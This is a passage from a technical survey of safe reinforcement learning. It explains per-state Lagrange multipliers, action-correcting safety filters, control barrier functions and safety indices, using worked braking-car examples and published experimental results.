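The plain method satisfies the speed limit only on average over the rounds. A smaller step size would make it switch less often, but the speed would still be either 0 or 2. The quadratic penalty applies as soon as the speed exceeds the limit, even before the multiplier has adjusted, and it makes a speed between 0 and 2 the best choice.

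ALaM also trains the multiplier network differently. FAC adjusts the network's parameters directly to raise the multiplier at states where the constraint is violated. But each parameter change affects many states at once, so the multipliers do not move by the intended amounts. ALaM first computes a target value for each multiplier, $\max\{0, \lambda(s) + \rho F(s)\}$, where $F(s)$ is the violation at state $s$, and then fits the network to these targets by least squares.

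Wherever the target is positive, ALaM's first regression step points in the same direction as FAC's update, because the gap between the target and the network's current output is exactly $\rho F(s)$. The two rules can differ at states where the target is zero, and in later steps if the targets stay fixed while the network moves towards them. In an ablation experiment, a version of ALaM with FAC's update rule still oscillated more and ended with worse results.

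The program also updates the multipliers more slowly than the policy. After every 200 policy updates, it updates the multipliers in five steps at a tenth of the policy's learning rate. While the average violation is too high, $\rho$ grows by 1% at a time, up to a maximum of 5.

The paper proves that the multipliers converge and that any policy the sequence settles on is optimal. The proof assumes that each update finds the exact optimum, that the network can represent any multiplier function, and that return is concave and the violation convex in the policy. Neural-network policies generally do not meet the last condition. The proof also assumes that an optimal multiplier function exists. None exists if a region of possible starting states is infeasible, because raising the multiplier there always increases the dual value. ALaM therefore addresses the oscillation but not the unlimited growth.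 When $\rho$ is 5, each target at a state where the violation is always at least 0.4 is at least 2 higher than the current multiplier.

The experiments relax the constraint on each state's expected discounted cost from zero to 0.1. This tolerance lets the multipliers fall as well as rise. It also allows a 10% chance of one immediate unsafe step in any state, so the trained policy does not have to satisfy the limit with probability one.

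On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs of four million steps each, ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost of the methods compared. The FAC version oscillated strongly and became too cautious on the harder tasks. Two methods that stabilise a single multiplier reduced the oscillations but often lost reward. The curves and normalised averages show the ranking more clearly than how often each policy still broke the limit. The comparison does not include SCPO or ASCPO.

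Maps of the learned multipliers show more directly what the network learned. In a task with obstacles, ALaM's multipliers rose around the obstacles as the robot's speed increased, which matches the longer stopping distance. The FAC network rated almost the whole area as dangerous at high speed. Inside the obstacles, ALaM's multipliers fell as speed increased, because a faster robot leaves sooner and accumulates less cost. This is correct for a cost that counts unsafe steps, but it would be wrong if the obstacle were a person and the harm depended on the force of impact.

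## Correcting each action before it is carried out

The training methods in the previous section learn what is dangerous by encountering it. A safety filter instead corrects each action before it is carried out, without changing the learning algorithm. It applies from the first training step, when the policy is still random, and works with any algorithm that outputs actions.

With a filter, the designer also doesn't have to search for the right penalty. In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target without touching an obstacle, and tried four penalties for a collision. With a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, because a collision only ended the episode and started a new one. With a penalty of 1,000, it stayed near its starting position instead of moving to the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 led to similar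 rewards, but 200 led to half as many collisions.

### A linear model of the next step

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, introduced the safety layer, a filter for systems with measurable safety signals such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. Each signal $\bar c_i(s)$ must stay at or below a limit $C_i$. The layer predicts the signal after the next step with a model that is linear in the action:

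$$\bar c_i(s') \approx \bar c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a.$$

The sensitivity vector $g_i(s)$ gives the effect of each action component on the signal. A small neural network computes it from the state and is trained by fitting the model's predictions to recorded steps with least squares. The records can come from any source, because training requires only single steps, not the policy that produced them.

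The layer then looks for the closest action that keeps every predicted signal within its limit:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\|a - a_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a \le C_i \text{ for all } i.$$

This is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. In general it needs an iterative solver. If a solution exists and at most one constraint is active, meaning that it forces a change in the action, the answer is a short formula:

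$$\lambda_i = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\bar c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a_{\text{prop}} - C_i}{g_i(s)^\top g_i(s)}\right\}, \qquad a_{\text{exec}} = a_{\text{prop}} - \lambda_{i^*}\, g_{i^*}(s),$$

where $i^*$ is the constraint with the largest $\lambda_i$.

Suppose a signal is at 0.6, its limit is 1, its sensitivity $g$ is (1, 1) and the policy proposes the action (0.5, 0.3). The predicted signal is 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.4, which is 0.4 too high. Dividing this excess by $g^\top g = 2$ gives $\lambda = 0.2$, so the layer subtracts 0.2 from both components. The robot carries out (0.3, 0.1), which brings the predicted signal down to exactly 1.

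Dalal and colleagues also tried a more flexible model, a network that takes both the state and the action as input, and corrected actions by gradient descent. This made unsafe actions safe, but it needed many calculations for each action, a carefully chosen step size and a separate penalty weight for each constraint. It could also stop at a poor local solution.

### Four tasks without a violation

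In the experiments, the agent steered a simulated ball or spaceship. It set the ball's velocity directly to follow a moving target inside a line segment or a cube, and it controlled the spaceship's thrust to reach a fixed target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Touching a boundary ended the episode.

Dalal and colleagues added the layer to Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm whose policy outputs one action per state. They compared it with plain DDPG and with reward shaping, which penalised the agent for coming near a boundary. They tried six starting distances for the penalty and kept the best for each task.

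With the safety layer, the agent committed no violations in any of the 10 training runs on any of the four tasks. With reward shaping, a substantial share of episodes ended in a violation at every distance tried, and the best distance differed between tasks without a clear pattern. The counts come from an evaluation episode after each training episode, so they cover the policy at every stage of learning but not while it was exploring.

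The layer also improved the reward. With it, the ball agents learned faster and reached the highest returns, and on the spaceship tasks only the version with the layer learned to reach the target. The spaceship received a reward only at the target, and without the layer it usually hit a wall first. This advantage depends on violations ending the episode. The results provide little evidence about how the layer would affect reward in tasks where the fastest route runs close to the danger.

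### Margins in place of a feasible set

A one-step prediction cannot show whether a state will inevitably lead to a violation later. Dalal and colleagues therefore gave the layer stricter limits than the real ones. The ball could move between 0 and 1 in each dimension, but the layer began to correct it outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. The spaceship had a margin of 0.05 in a corridor of width 1.

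These hand-set margins are used in place of the feasible set, and a fixed margin works well only over a limited range of speeds. Suppose the car from the braking example starts braking at full force 2.5 m from the wall. It stops in time from 5 m/s, but from 10 m/s it hits the wall at 8.7 m/s. A margin of 10 m would be enough at 10 m/s but would keep a slow car needlessly far away. Dalal and colleagues accept this restriction by limiting their claim to physical systems in which correcting one or a few actions is enough to restore safety.

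The margin also has to make up for a gap in the model. The formula predicts that the signal will not change if the action is zero, which is right for the ball, whose action is its velocity, but wrong for the spaceship, which keeps drifting when its engines are off. The missing drift may explain why Dalal and colleagues got more accurate predictions but a less effective layer when they recorded data with one random thrust or velocity per episode instead of a new one at each step. Under constant thrust, a ship moves in the direction it is pushed, so fitting the model can count the drift as an effect of the current action. The model then overestimates how much a correction can achieve.

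The model was trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. These episodes could end in a violation, and the count of zero violations excludes them. Dalal and colleagues compare this phase with a real plant, where an operator would set a conservative limit and a backup controller would take over when the system crossed it. That defence is reasonable if such a controller exists, but the backup then provides the safety while the layer is learning its model.

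### Constraints that bind together or exclude each other

The short formula corrects for only one constraint. Suppose a ball is near a corner, with both signals at 0.9, both limits at 1 and sensitivities of (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the proposed action (0.5, 0.3), the two values of $\lambda$ are 0.4 and 0.2. The formula uses the larger one and returns (0.1, 0.3), so the second signal is predicted to reach 1.2, above its limit. Correcting for both constraints gives (0.1, 0.1). Dalal and colleagues saw no problems near corners in their tasks, perhaps because the margin left time to correct the second signal a step later.

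They suggest several remedies. The program can merge related signals, for example by monitoring only the distance to the nearest wall. It can also try every combination of constraints that might be active, but if three out of 20 can be active at once, there are 1,140 combinations to check. A full solver handles the general case.

OptLayer uses such a solver, an interior-point method that usually converges in about five iterations. Pham and colleagues applied OptLayer to a six-joint industrial arm with 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints. The collision constraints limit how fast the arm may approach an obstacle, and the permitted speed falls to zero at a chosen distance. In simulation, the arm had no collisions in 7,000 training episodes, and the layer added about 4 milliseconds to each step. A real arm then trained for six hours next to a cake without touching it.

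These constraints also worked in situations that did not occur in training. When the experimenters moved an obstacle towards the arm, the arm moved away. But OptLayer relies on expert knowledge, whereas the method of Dalal and colleagues relies on data. A program can read the joint limits from the manufacturer's files, but someone has to build the collision shapes by hand. Pham and colleagues also point out that even a well-defined constraint depends on accurate vision.

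The program has no solution when no allowed action can satisfy the constraint, and changing the solver does not help. Suppose a signal is at 1.3, its limit is 1, its sensitivity is (0.1, 0.1) and each component of the action must lie between −1 and 1. For the proposal (0.5, 0.3), the short formula returns (−1.4, −1.6), which the motors cannot carry out. Even (−1, −1), the allowed action that lowers the signal the most, leaves it at 1.1. Dalal and colleagues assume that a solution exists and specify no fallback. A large penalty can replace the hard constraint, as in FAITH, so that the filter selects the least harmful action.

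Another option is to choose the constraints so that an agent that starts in a state with a permitted action always has one. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, do this by requiring every permitted action to leave a safe way to continue. To build such constraints, they suggest robust model predictive control, which plans ahead and keeps every trajectory that the disturbances could produce within the limits. The filter then needs most of what a designer would need to compute a feasible set, including a model with bounded errors.

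### Looking further ahead with a learned cost

The unrolling safety layer replaces the one-step model with a learned estimate of all future cost, $Q_c(s,a)$. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, combine two stages. They first train the policy to minimise

$$-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \kappa \max\{Q_c(s,\pi(s)) - \delta,\ 0\},$$

with a fixed penalty weight $\kappa = 5$ and a cost limit $\delta = 0.1$. The layer then corrects the policy's action in up to 20 small steps:

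$$a^{k+1} = a^k - \frac{\eta}{Z_k}\,\nabla_a \max\{Q_c(s,a^k) - \delta,\ 0\}.$$

The factor $Z_k$ is the size of the gradient's largest component, so with $\eta = 0.05$ no component of the action changes by more than 0.05 per step. If $Q_c$ rose as the signal does in the worked example, each step would subtract 0.05 from both components, and the action would reach (0.3, 0.1) after four steps. This method is similar to the gradient descent that Dalal and colleagues rejected, but it starts from a policy already trained for safety.

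Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with five training runs each. For four of these tasks, the table gives the percentage of steps with a violation after training. FAC is the method with per-state multipliers.

| Task | No constraint | Safety layer | FAC | Unrolling safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 95.34 | 12.73 | 1.07 | 0.63 |
| Balancing a pole | 12.89 | 6.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
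| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.56 | 6.28 | 3.48 | 0.17 |
| Driving in traffic | 3.81 | 2.59 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Zhang and colleagues blame the older layer's linear model and short horizon, an explanation consistent with the layer's poor results on the swimmer in the SCPO experiments. Their test also put the layer at a disadvantage because the cost was 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, whereas Dalal and colleagues designed it for signals that change smoothly.

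In an ablation on the speed-limit task, 38.87% of steps broke the limit with the correction alone, 5.05% with the trained policy alone, and 0.63% with both. This is evidence against correcting actions without also changing how the policy is trained, at least when the correction starts far from any safe action.

Looking further ahead also loses some of the filter's original advantages. The layer has to learn $Q_c$ from violations during training, which Zhang and colleagues do not aim to prevent. In the driving task, 1.30% of training steps were unsafe. Choosing an action takes five times as long as with the unconstrained policy, although the layer still makes 400 decisions per second. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), a work on autonomous driving, still uses the method as a baseline.

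### Many proposals, one executed action

A filter that keeps the agent safe can still hinder learning. In the worked example, the layer changes (0.5, 0.3), (0.4, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.6) to the same action, (0.3, 0.1). All three proposals therefore lead to the same next state and reward, so the agent cannot learn from experience which of them is closest to safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing.

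Suppose the return is highest at the action (0, 0), which is safe, and falls with the squared distance from it. The policy proposes (0.5, 0.3). Moving the proposal a little straight towards the safe set doesn't change the action carried out, so the gradient in that direction is zero. The gradient therefore points along the boundary, and following it moves the proposal to (0.4, 0.4), where it stops. The robot then carries out (0.2, 0.2), the best action on the boundary, and never reaches the better action (0, 0) inside the safe set.

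*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (Lin, Hung and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by separating the constraint from the policy update. In each state, the algorithm takes a Frank-Wolfe step, which moves from one permitted action towards another that is expected to give a higher return. It then trains the policy to imitate the resulting action. In the example, the search starts from (0.2, 0.2) itself, where moving further inside the permitted set does improve the return.

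### Correcting the gradient

Learning can also go wrong if the algorithm ignores the filter. Gros and colleagues first consider Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the value of every action and picks the best. Projecting the best unconstrained action onto the safe set does not generally give the best safe action. Suppose the ideal action is (0.5, 0.3) and an error in the first component reduces the return ten times as much as the same error in the second. The projected action, (0.3, 0.1), loses 0.44 units of return, while the best safe action, about (0.46, −0.06), loses only 0.15. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend searching for the highest-value action among the safe ones.

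For a policy that outputs one action per state, they derive a correction to the gradient. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $A$ the advantage of an action under the filtered policy. The correct gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\, M(s)\, \nabla_a A(s,a_{\text{exec}})\right].$$

With linear constraints, the matrix $M$ keeps the directions along the active constraints and removes the others. It is the identity if no constraint is active, and zero if the constraints block every direction. For the sensitivity (1, 1),

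$$M = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now suppose the return is highest at (1, 1), outside the safe set. At the executed action (0.3, 0.1), the gradient of the return is (1.4, 1.8). An algorithm that ignores the filter keeps pushing the proposal outwards, although this does not change what the robot does. If the policy is a neural network, the push also changes its actions in other states and may make them worse. Multiplying the gradient by $M$ leaves (−0.2, 0.2), the part that affects the executed action.

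The correction removes the bias but not the zero gradient. If the return is highest at (0, 0) instead, the uncorrected gradient is (−0.6, −0.2), which pushes the proposal back towards the safe set. Multiplying it by $M$ gives (−0.2, 0.2), which no longer does so.

For policies that sample their actions, Gros and colleagues find a simpler rule. The algorithm should adjust the probability of the action that the policy proposed, using the advantage of the action that the robot carried out:

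$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{prop}} \mid s)\, A(s,a_{\text{exec}})\right].$$

An earlier experiment with OptLayer fits this rule. Pham and colleagues trained the industrial arm in several ways and counted the episodes until the average reward reached 700:

| Training method | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| No filter | 5,350 |
| Filter, learning from proposed actions | 4,950 |
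| Filter, learning from corrected actions | never reached |
| Filter, learning from both, with a penalty for unsafe proposals | 3,250 |

Learning only from corrected actions treats them as if the policy had sampled them, even though it proposed different actions. The combined method does the same in its second update, so this mismatch does not explain why it learned fastest. Its first update penalises unsafe proposals, which may bring the policy's proposals close enough to the corrected actions that the mismatch does little harm.

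### Inside the policy or inside the environment

A designer can treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it, or treat it as part of the environment and let the agent learn its effects. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, found the second option surprisingly effective. It also requires less computation, because the program computes the projection only when the agent acts and not at every update.

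Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. For Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), which samples its actions and learns a value only for each state, the updates are identical too. The choice matters for algorithms such as TD3, an improved version of DDPG. If the filter is part of the policy, the zero gradient is mathematically guaranteed. If it is part of the environment, the gradient vanishes only to the extent that the critic has learned that all aliased proposals have the same value, so an inaccurate critic can help by keeping the gradient from vanishing.

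They tested both options on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building energy management task, with seven training runs each. With TD3, differentiating through the filter was slightly better on the pendulum, but treating it as part of the environment was clearly better on the other three tasks. Several runs that differentiated through the filter failed to converge.

The usual remedy is to penalise the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. In the environment version, this penalty is part of the reward, so the critic also learns which actions will lead to corrections later. In the policy version, designers usually add the penalty to the training loss, where it covers only the current step. This loss also shrinks as the proposed action approaches the boundary of the safe set, so it does not move the policy further inside. Markgraf and colleagues instead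 train a second critic to predict future penalties. The second critic worked better on the three tasks where safety and reward mostly align, but the simpler loss worked better for navigation, where the best route runs along the obstacles.

With these remedies, at least one policy version matched or beat the environment version on every task. The comparison somewhat favours the policy version, because it had the better of two remedies to choose from while the environment version had only one, with each remedy at the best of four penalty weights. The policy version also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The penalties change what the agent optimises, and with A2C they slightly lowered the return in the navigation task.

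Some algorithms compute the policy's gradient by differentiating through the simulator. The designer then has no such choice, because the gradient has to pass through the filter wherever it is placed. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, 2025) adapts existing filters to this setting by changing how they map unsafe actions to safe ones and how they pass gradients back.

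## Control barrier functions and safety indices

A safety layer often corrects too late if its constraint only limits the distance to a wall after the next step. The car from the braking example needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s, but with 0.1-second steps, a one-step distance check accepts every action until the car is about 1 m from the wall. The fixed margins of Dalal and colleagues only partly solve this problem.

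A more systematic solution from control theory is to replace distance with a function of the whole state. The designer chooses this function so that whenever the current action meets a certain condition, an action that meets it will also be available at the next step. The filter can then keep the system safe at all later steps by checking only the current action at each step.

### The barrier condition

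Let $\psi(s)$ be zero or positive in a chosen safe set and negative outside it. (Most papers call this function $h$, but here $h$ remains the constraint function, which has the opposite sign.) In continuous time, $\psi$ is a control barrier function if every state in the safe set has an allowed action with

$$\dot\psi(s,a) \ge -\alpha\,\psi(s),$$

where $\dot\psi$ is the rate of change of $\psi$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly $\psi$ may fall, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. The general definition replaces $\alpha\psi$ with any continuous, increasing function of $\psi$ that is zero at zero and unbounded in both directions.

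The proof that this keeps the system safe takes one line. If the condition holds throughout a run, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\alpha t}\psi\right) = e^{\alpha t}\left(\dot\psi + \alpha\psi\right) \ge 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \psi(s_t) \ge e^{-\alpha t}\,\psi(s_0) \ge 0.$$

In discrete time the condition is

$$\psi(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,\psi(s_t), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1,$$

and applying it repeatedly gives $\psi(s_t) \ge (1-\eta)^t\,\psi(s_0) \ge 0$. With $\eta = 1$, the condition requires only that the next state be in the safe set, just like a plain one-step check. The important difference is in the choice of $\psi$. Every state in the safe set must have an action that meets the condition, and distance alone does not guarantee this.

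*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) explains that control barrier functions developed from barrier certificates, which engineers use to verify systems. Control barrier functions extend these certificates to systems whose controller still has to be designed. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) also covers a reciprocal form, which grows without bound as the state approaches the boundary of the safe set.

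### The braking car

For the car, a suitable barrier is the distance that would be left after full braking, $\psi = x - v^2/2b$. Let $u$ be the acceleration. The distance changes at rate $-v$ and the speed at rate $u$, so $\dot\psi = -v - vu/b$. For a moving car, the barrier condition becomes

$$u \le -b + \frac{\alpha\, b\,\psi}{v}.$$

When the car is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, with $b = 5$ m/s² and $\alpha = 1$ per second, $\psi$ is 2 m. The upper limit on acceleration is $-5 + 5 \cdot 2/10 = -4$ m/s², so the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 0, the filter changes it to −4 m/s², the closest value that meets the condition.

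The rate $\alpha$ determines how early the filter intervenes. The table shows the highest acceleration it allows at 10 m/s, in m/s², for a car that can accelerate at up to 5 m/s²:

| Distance to the wall | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0 | no restriction | no restriction |
| 40 m | −2 | no restriction | no restriction |
| 20 m | −4 | 0 | no restriction |
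| 12 m | −4.8 | −4 | 0 |
| 10 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

All three settings are safe in theory. A low rate makes the car brake long before it has to, while a high rate leaves little room for delays or model errors. As long as $\psi$ is not negative, the limit is never below $-b$, so the brakes are strong enough.

This barrier is the reachability value from the second section with its sign reversed, $\psi = -V_h^*$. The Bellman equation for $V_h^*$ implies that some action keeps the value from rising, so the same action keeps $-V_h^*$ from falling and meets the discrete barrier condition. A designer who can compute the feasible set therefore already has a barrier. Barriers are most useful when the feasible set takes too much computation to find, because any function that meets the condition works, even if its safe set is smaller than the feasible set.

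### When the action changes only the speed

If the barrier is the distance $x$, then $\psi = x$ and $\dot\psi = -v$, where $v$ is the closing speed. The resulting condition, $v \le \alpha x$, does not contain the acceleration, so it restricts the state but not the action. At 12 m and 10 m/s with $\alpha = 1$, every acceleration satisfies the condition. A fraction of a second later the condition fails, and no acceleration can restore it immediately.

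A high-order barrier function solves this by applying the condition twice. Let $\psi_0 = x$ and define

$$\psi_1 = \dot\psi_0 + \alpha_1\psi_0 = \alpha_1 x - v.$$

If $\psi_1$ stays nonnegative, $\psi_0$ meets the barrier condition and the car stays clear of the wall. The filter therefore enforces $\dot\psi_1 \ge -\alpha_2\psi_1$, which does contain the acceleration:

$$u \le \alpha_2(\alpha_1 x - v) - \alpha_1 v.$$

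*High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a quadratic program with such constraints keeps the system in the intersection of all the sets involved, which here means $x \ge 0$ and $v \le \alpha_1 x$.

The brakes must also be strong enough to meet the filter's acceleration limit. With $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 1$, the limit at 12 m and 10 m/s is −8 m/s², but the brakes can reach only −5 m/s². No available action satisfies the filter, even though the car could still stop in time. At the edge of the set, where $v = \alpha_1 x$, the limit is $-\alpha_1 v$, so the brakes can meet it at every speed up to $v_{\max}$ only if $\alpha_1 v_{\max} \le b$. With $b = 5$ m/s² and a top speed of 10 m/s, $\alpha_1$ can be at most 0.5 s⁻¹.

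This choice excludes many feasible states. With $\alpha_1 = 0.5$, the car must stay at least 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, which is twice its stopping distance, and at least 10 m at 5 m/s, which is four times its stopping distance. The ratio rises at lower speeds because the required distance is proportional to speed, whereas the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

### Safety indices

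Liu and Tomizuka developed a related method in 2014, the safe set algorithm. It uses a safety index $\phi$, which is positive in dangerous states and combines the original constraint with its rates of change. For a robot at distance $d$ from an obstacle, with a minimum permitted distance $d_{\min}$, Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use

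$$\phi = \sigma + d_{\min}^n - d^n - k\dot d,$$

where $\sigma$ is a margin, $n$ shapes the dependence on distance and $k$ sets the weight on speed. The index rises as the robot gets closer or approaches faster.

The controller must reduce the index at a fixed minimum rate whenever $\phi \ge 0$, and may take any action when $\phi < 0$. A barrier filter instead gradually slows the approach to the boundary, so the two methods can treat the same proposed action differently even if their safe sets are identical.

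Liu and Tomizuka showed that a suitable action always exists if the controls have no limits. With limited controls, the designer must choose the parameters carefully. Zhao and colleagues derive a sufficient condition for a robot that moves in a plane, where $a_{\min}$ is the strongest braking (a negative number):

$$\frac{n\left(\sigma + d_{\min}^n + k v_{\max}\right)^{(n-1)/n}}{k} \le \frac{-a_{\min}}{v_{\max}}.$$

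For $n = 1$ this reduces to $k \ge v_{\max}/(-a_{\min})$, so the car needs $k \ge 2$ seconds, the same requirement as $\alpha_1 \le 0.5$ above. Setting $n = 1/2$ and $k = 1/\sqrt{2b}$, with no margins, would reproduce the exact braking boundary. Zhao and colleagues allow any positive $n$, but one step of their proof works only for $n \ge 1$, which excludes $n = 1/2$.

The condition applies to very short time steps. With longer steps, a robot can cross the safety boundary before its next decision, so the margin $\sigma$ must exceed the distance it can close in one step. At 10 m/s and 0.1 seconds per step, that is 1 m. In a small test, the controller assumed steps of 0.00001 seconds while the simulated robot moved in steps of 0.01 seconds, and the index jumped to a large positive value partway through the run. When the controller used the correct step length, the index fell steadily below zero.

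Both versions also assume that at most one obstacle is critical at a time, so the proof does not cover cases where two nearby obstacles require opposite manoeuvres.

### Searching a simulator for a safe action

A quadratic program needs a formula that shows how the action affects the barrier. The implicit safe set algorithm, which Zhao, He and Liu introduced in 2021, needs only a black-box simulator that returns the next state $f(s,a)$ for any state and action. It looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

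$$\phi(f(s,a)) \le \max\{\phi(s) - \eta,\ 0\}.$$

The program starts at the proposed action and searches in several random directions, doubling the step size until it reaches a safe action or leaves the permitted range. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the last unsafe action and the first safe one to locate the boundary. Suppose the policy proposes an acceleration of 2 and only values of −4 or below are safe. With a first step of 1, the search tries 1, −1 and −5. Since −5 is safe, it narrows the interval between −5 and −1 and returns about −4. If no direction leads to a safe action, the program tests an increasingly fine grid of actions.

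Zhao and colleagues prove that the search finishes after finitely many steps if the safe actions fill at least a small region. This result and the rule for choosing $\phi$ together ensure that the robot stays in the safe set. A robot that starts outside the set reaches it in finite time if an additional rule stops it from circling an obstacle forever. The proofs assume that the simulator is exact and that the robot can produce any combination of acceleration and turning within its limits.

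They tested the filter in Safety Gym with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm without constraints. A point robot had to reach a goal or push a box to one. The next table gives reward and cost per episode as fractions of plain PPO's, averaged over five training runs with the larger hazards:

| Method | Goal, 4 hazards: reward | Goal, 4 hazards: cost | Push, 4 hazards: reward | Push, 4 hazards: cost |
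|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| CPO | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Linear safety layer | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Implicit safe set algorithm | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

The filter had zero reported cost on all eight tasks, both at the end of training and averaged over training. Its reward averaged 95% of the other constrained methods' reward. However, unlike the other methods, it could test actions in the same physics simulator that ran the task. The results therefore show how well a filter can perform with an exact model, but not how well it performs when the model has errors.

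In one randomly chosen unsafe state, no action reduced a safety index based only on distance. Adding the speed term made some actions safe, and a larger $k$ made more of them safe, but the reward fell because the robot became more cautious.

The search takes a lot of computation, almost all of it in the simulator. Using three search directions instead of ten cut the computing time by 70% but lowered the return by 26%.

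### Combining a barrier with a learned model

If the designer has only a rough model, the agent can learn the rest from data. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) combines a barrier filter, a policy that learns from reward, and a model that improves during training. The two surveys in the first section disagree about this method, called RL-CBF.

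The system follows $s' = f(s) + g(s)a + d(s)$, where $f$ and $g$ are known and $d$ is not. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, estimates $d(s)$ with mean $\mu(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(s)$. The barrier is linear, $\psi(s) = p^\top s + q$. Let $\hat s$ be the predicted next state after the correction $a_{\text{corr}}$ to the policy's action. The filter solves

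$$\min_{a_{\text{corr}},\,\varepsilon}\ \|a_{\text{corr}}\| + K\varepsilon \quad\text{subject to}\quad p^\top \hat s + q - k_\delta |p|^\top\sigma(s) \ge (1-\eta)\,\psi(s) - \varepsilon,$$

and keeps the corrected action within the motors' limits. The term with $k_\delta$ subtracts a margin for uncertainty, with $k_\delta = 2$ for about 95% confidence. As data accumulate, $\sigma$ shrinks and the filter becomes less cautious.

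The slack variable $\varepsilon$ ensures that the program always has a solution. Its weight $K$ is very large, for example $10^{12}$, so the filter relaxes the condition only when no allowed action satisfies it. If $\varepsilon$ never exceeds $\varepsilon_{\max}$, the system stays where $\psi \ge -\varepsilon_{\max}/\eta$. With $\varepsilon_{\max} = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$, $\psi$ can fall as low as $-0.1$, which is beyond the boundary at $\psi = 0$. The 2016 work on robustness similarly shows that disturbances enlarge the set that the system is guaranteed to stay in.

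Cheng and colleagues state that the system remains in the safe set with probability at least $1-\delta$, but their confidence bound applies to a single prediction. If each bound failed independently 5% of the time, all 100 bounds in a 100-step run would hold only 0.6% of the time, although a failed bound need not cause a violation. The later paper *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) combines a Gaussian process with a safety index and claims safety with probability $1-\delta$ only for the next step.

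The filter also guides learning. If the filter and the learning algorithm are simply combined, the algorithm updates the policy around the unsafe actions it proposed, even though the robot carried out different ones. RL-CBF therefore adds the corrections from earlier training rounds to the next policy, so learning continues from the behaviour the filter allowed. Storing every earlier policy would be impractical, so a neural network approximates the sum of these corrections. The current filter still checks the final action, so errors in this network do not affect the safety argument.

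In the first experiment, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, and the filter's model overestimated both the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. The filtered agent never left the safe region during training, whether it learned with TRPO or DDPG. At first, the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the region. By the end, it no longer intervened because the policy kept the pendulum upright. Without the filter, both algorithms violated the limit severely during training.

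The second experiment simulated five cars in a line. The agent controlled the fourth car, had to stay at least 2 m from its neighbours and tried to save fuel. Its model of its own car ignored drag, and its models of the neighbouring drivers were inaccurate. The filtered agents had no violations, while almost all runs without the filter included collisions. The filtered version of DDPG stayed safe even though it never learned to drive well.

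The linear barrier limits where this approach works. For example, it cannot represent the squared speed in the car's stopping distance. In the pendulum simulation, torque changes the angle within a single step, but only in proportion to the square of the step length, so a fast swing near the edge may be impossible to stop. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a valid safe set and that computing one is difficult.

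### Learning from violations that never happen

A policy that always trains behind a filter may never learn to avoid danger itself. S-3PO, which Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) present in *Learn With Imagination*, uses the implicit safe set algorithm during training and teaches the policy to manage without it. For each proposed action, the simulator computes how much higher the safety index would have been without the correction:

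$$\Delta\phi = \phi(f(s,a_{\text{prop}})) - \phi(f(s,a_{\text{exec}})).$$

This imaginary cost is zero if the filter leaves the action unchanged and positive if it intervenes. S-3PO then uses SCPO's method to limit the expected maximum imaginary cost in an episode to zero.

The imaginary cost contains more information than the size of the correction. For the car, braking harder by 1 m/s² changes the barrier's rate of change by 2 m/s at a speed of 10 m/s but by only 0.2 m/s at 1 m/s. In a test with four hazards, the imaginary cost led to fewer violations than a cost based on the size of the correction.

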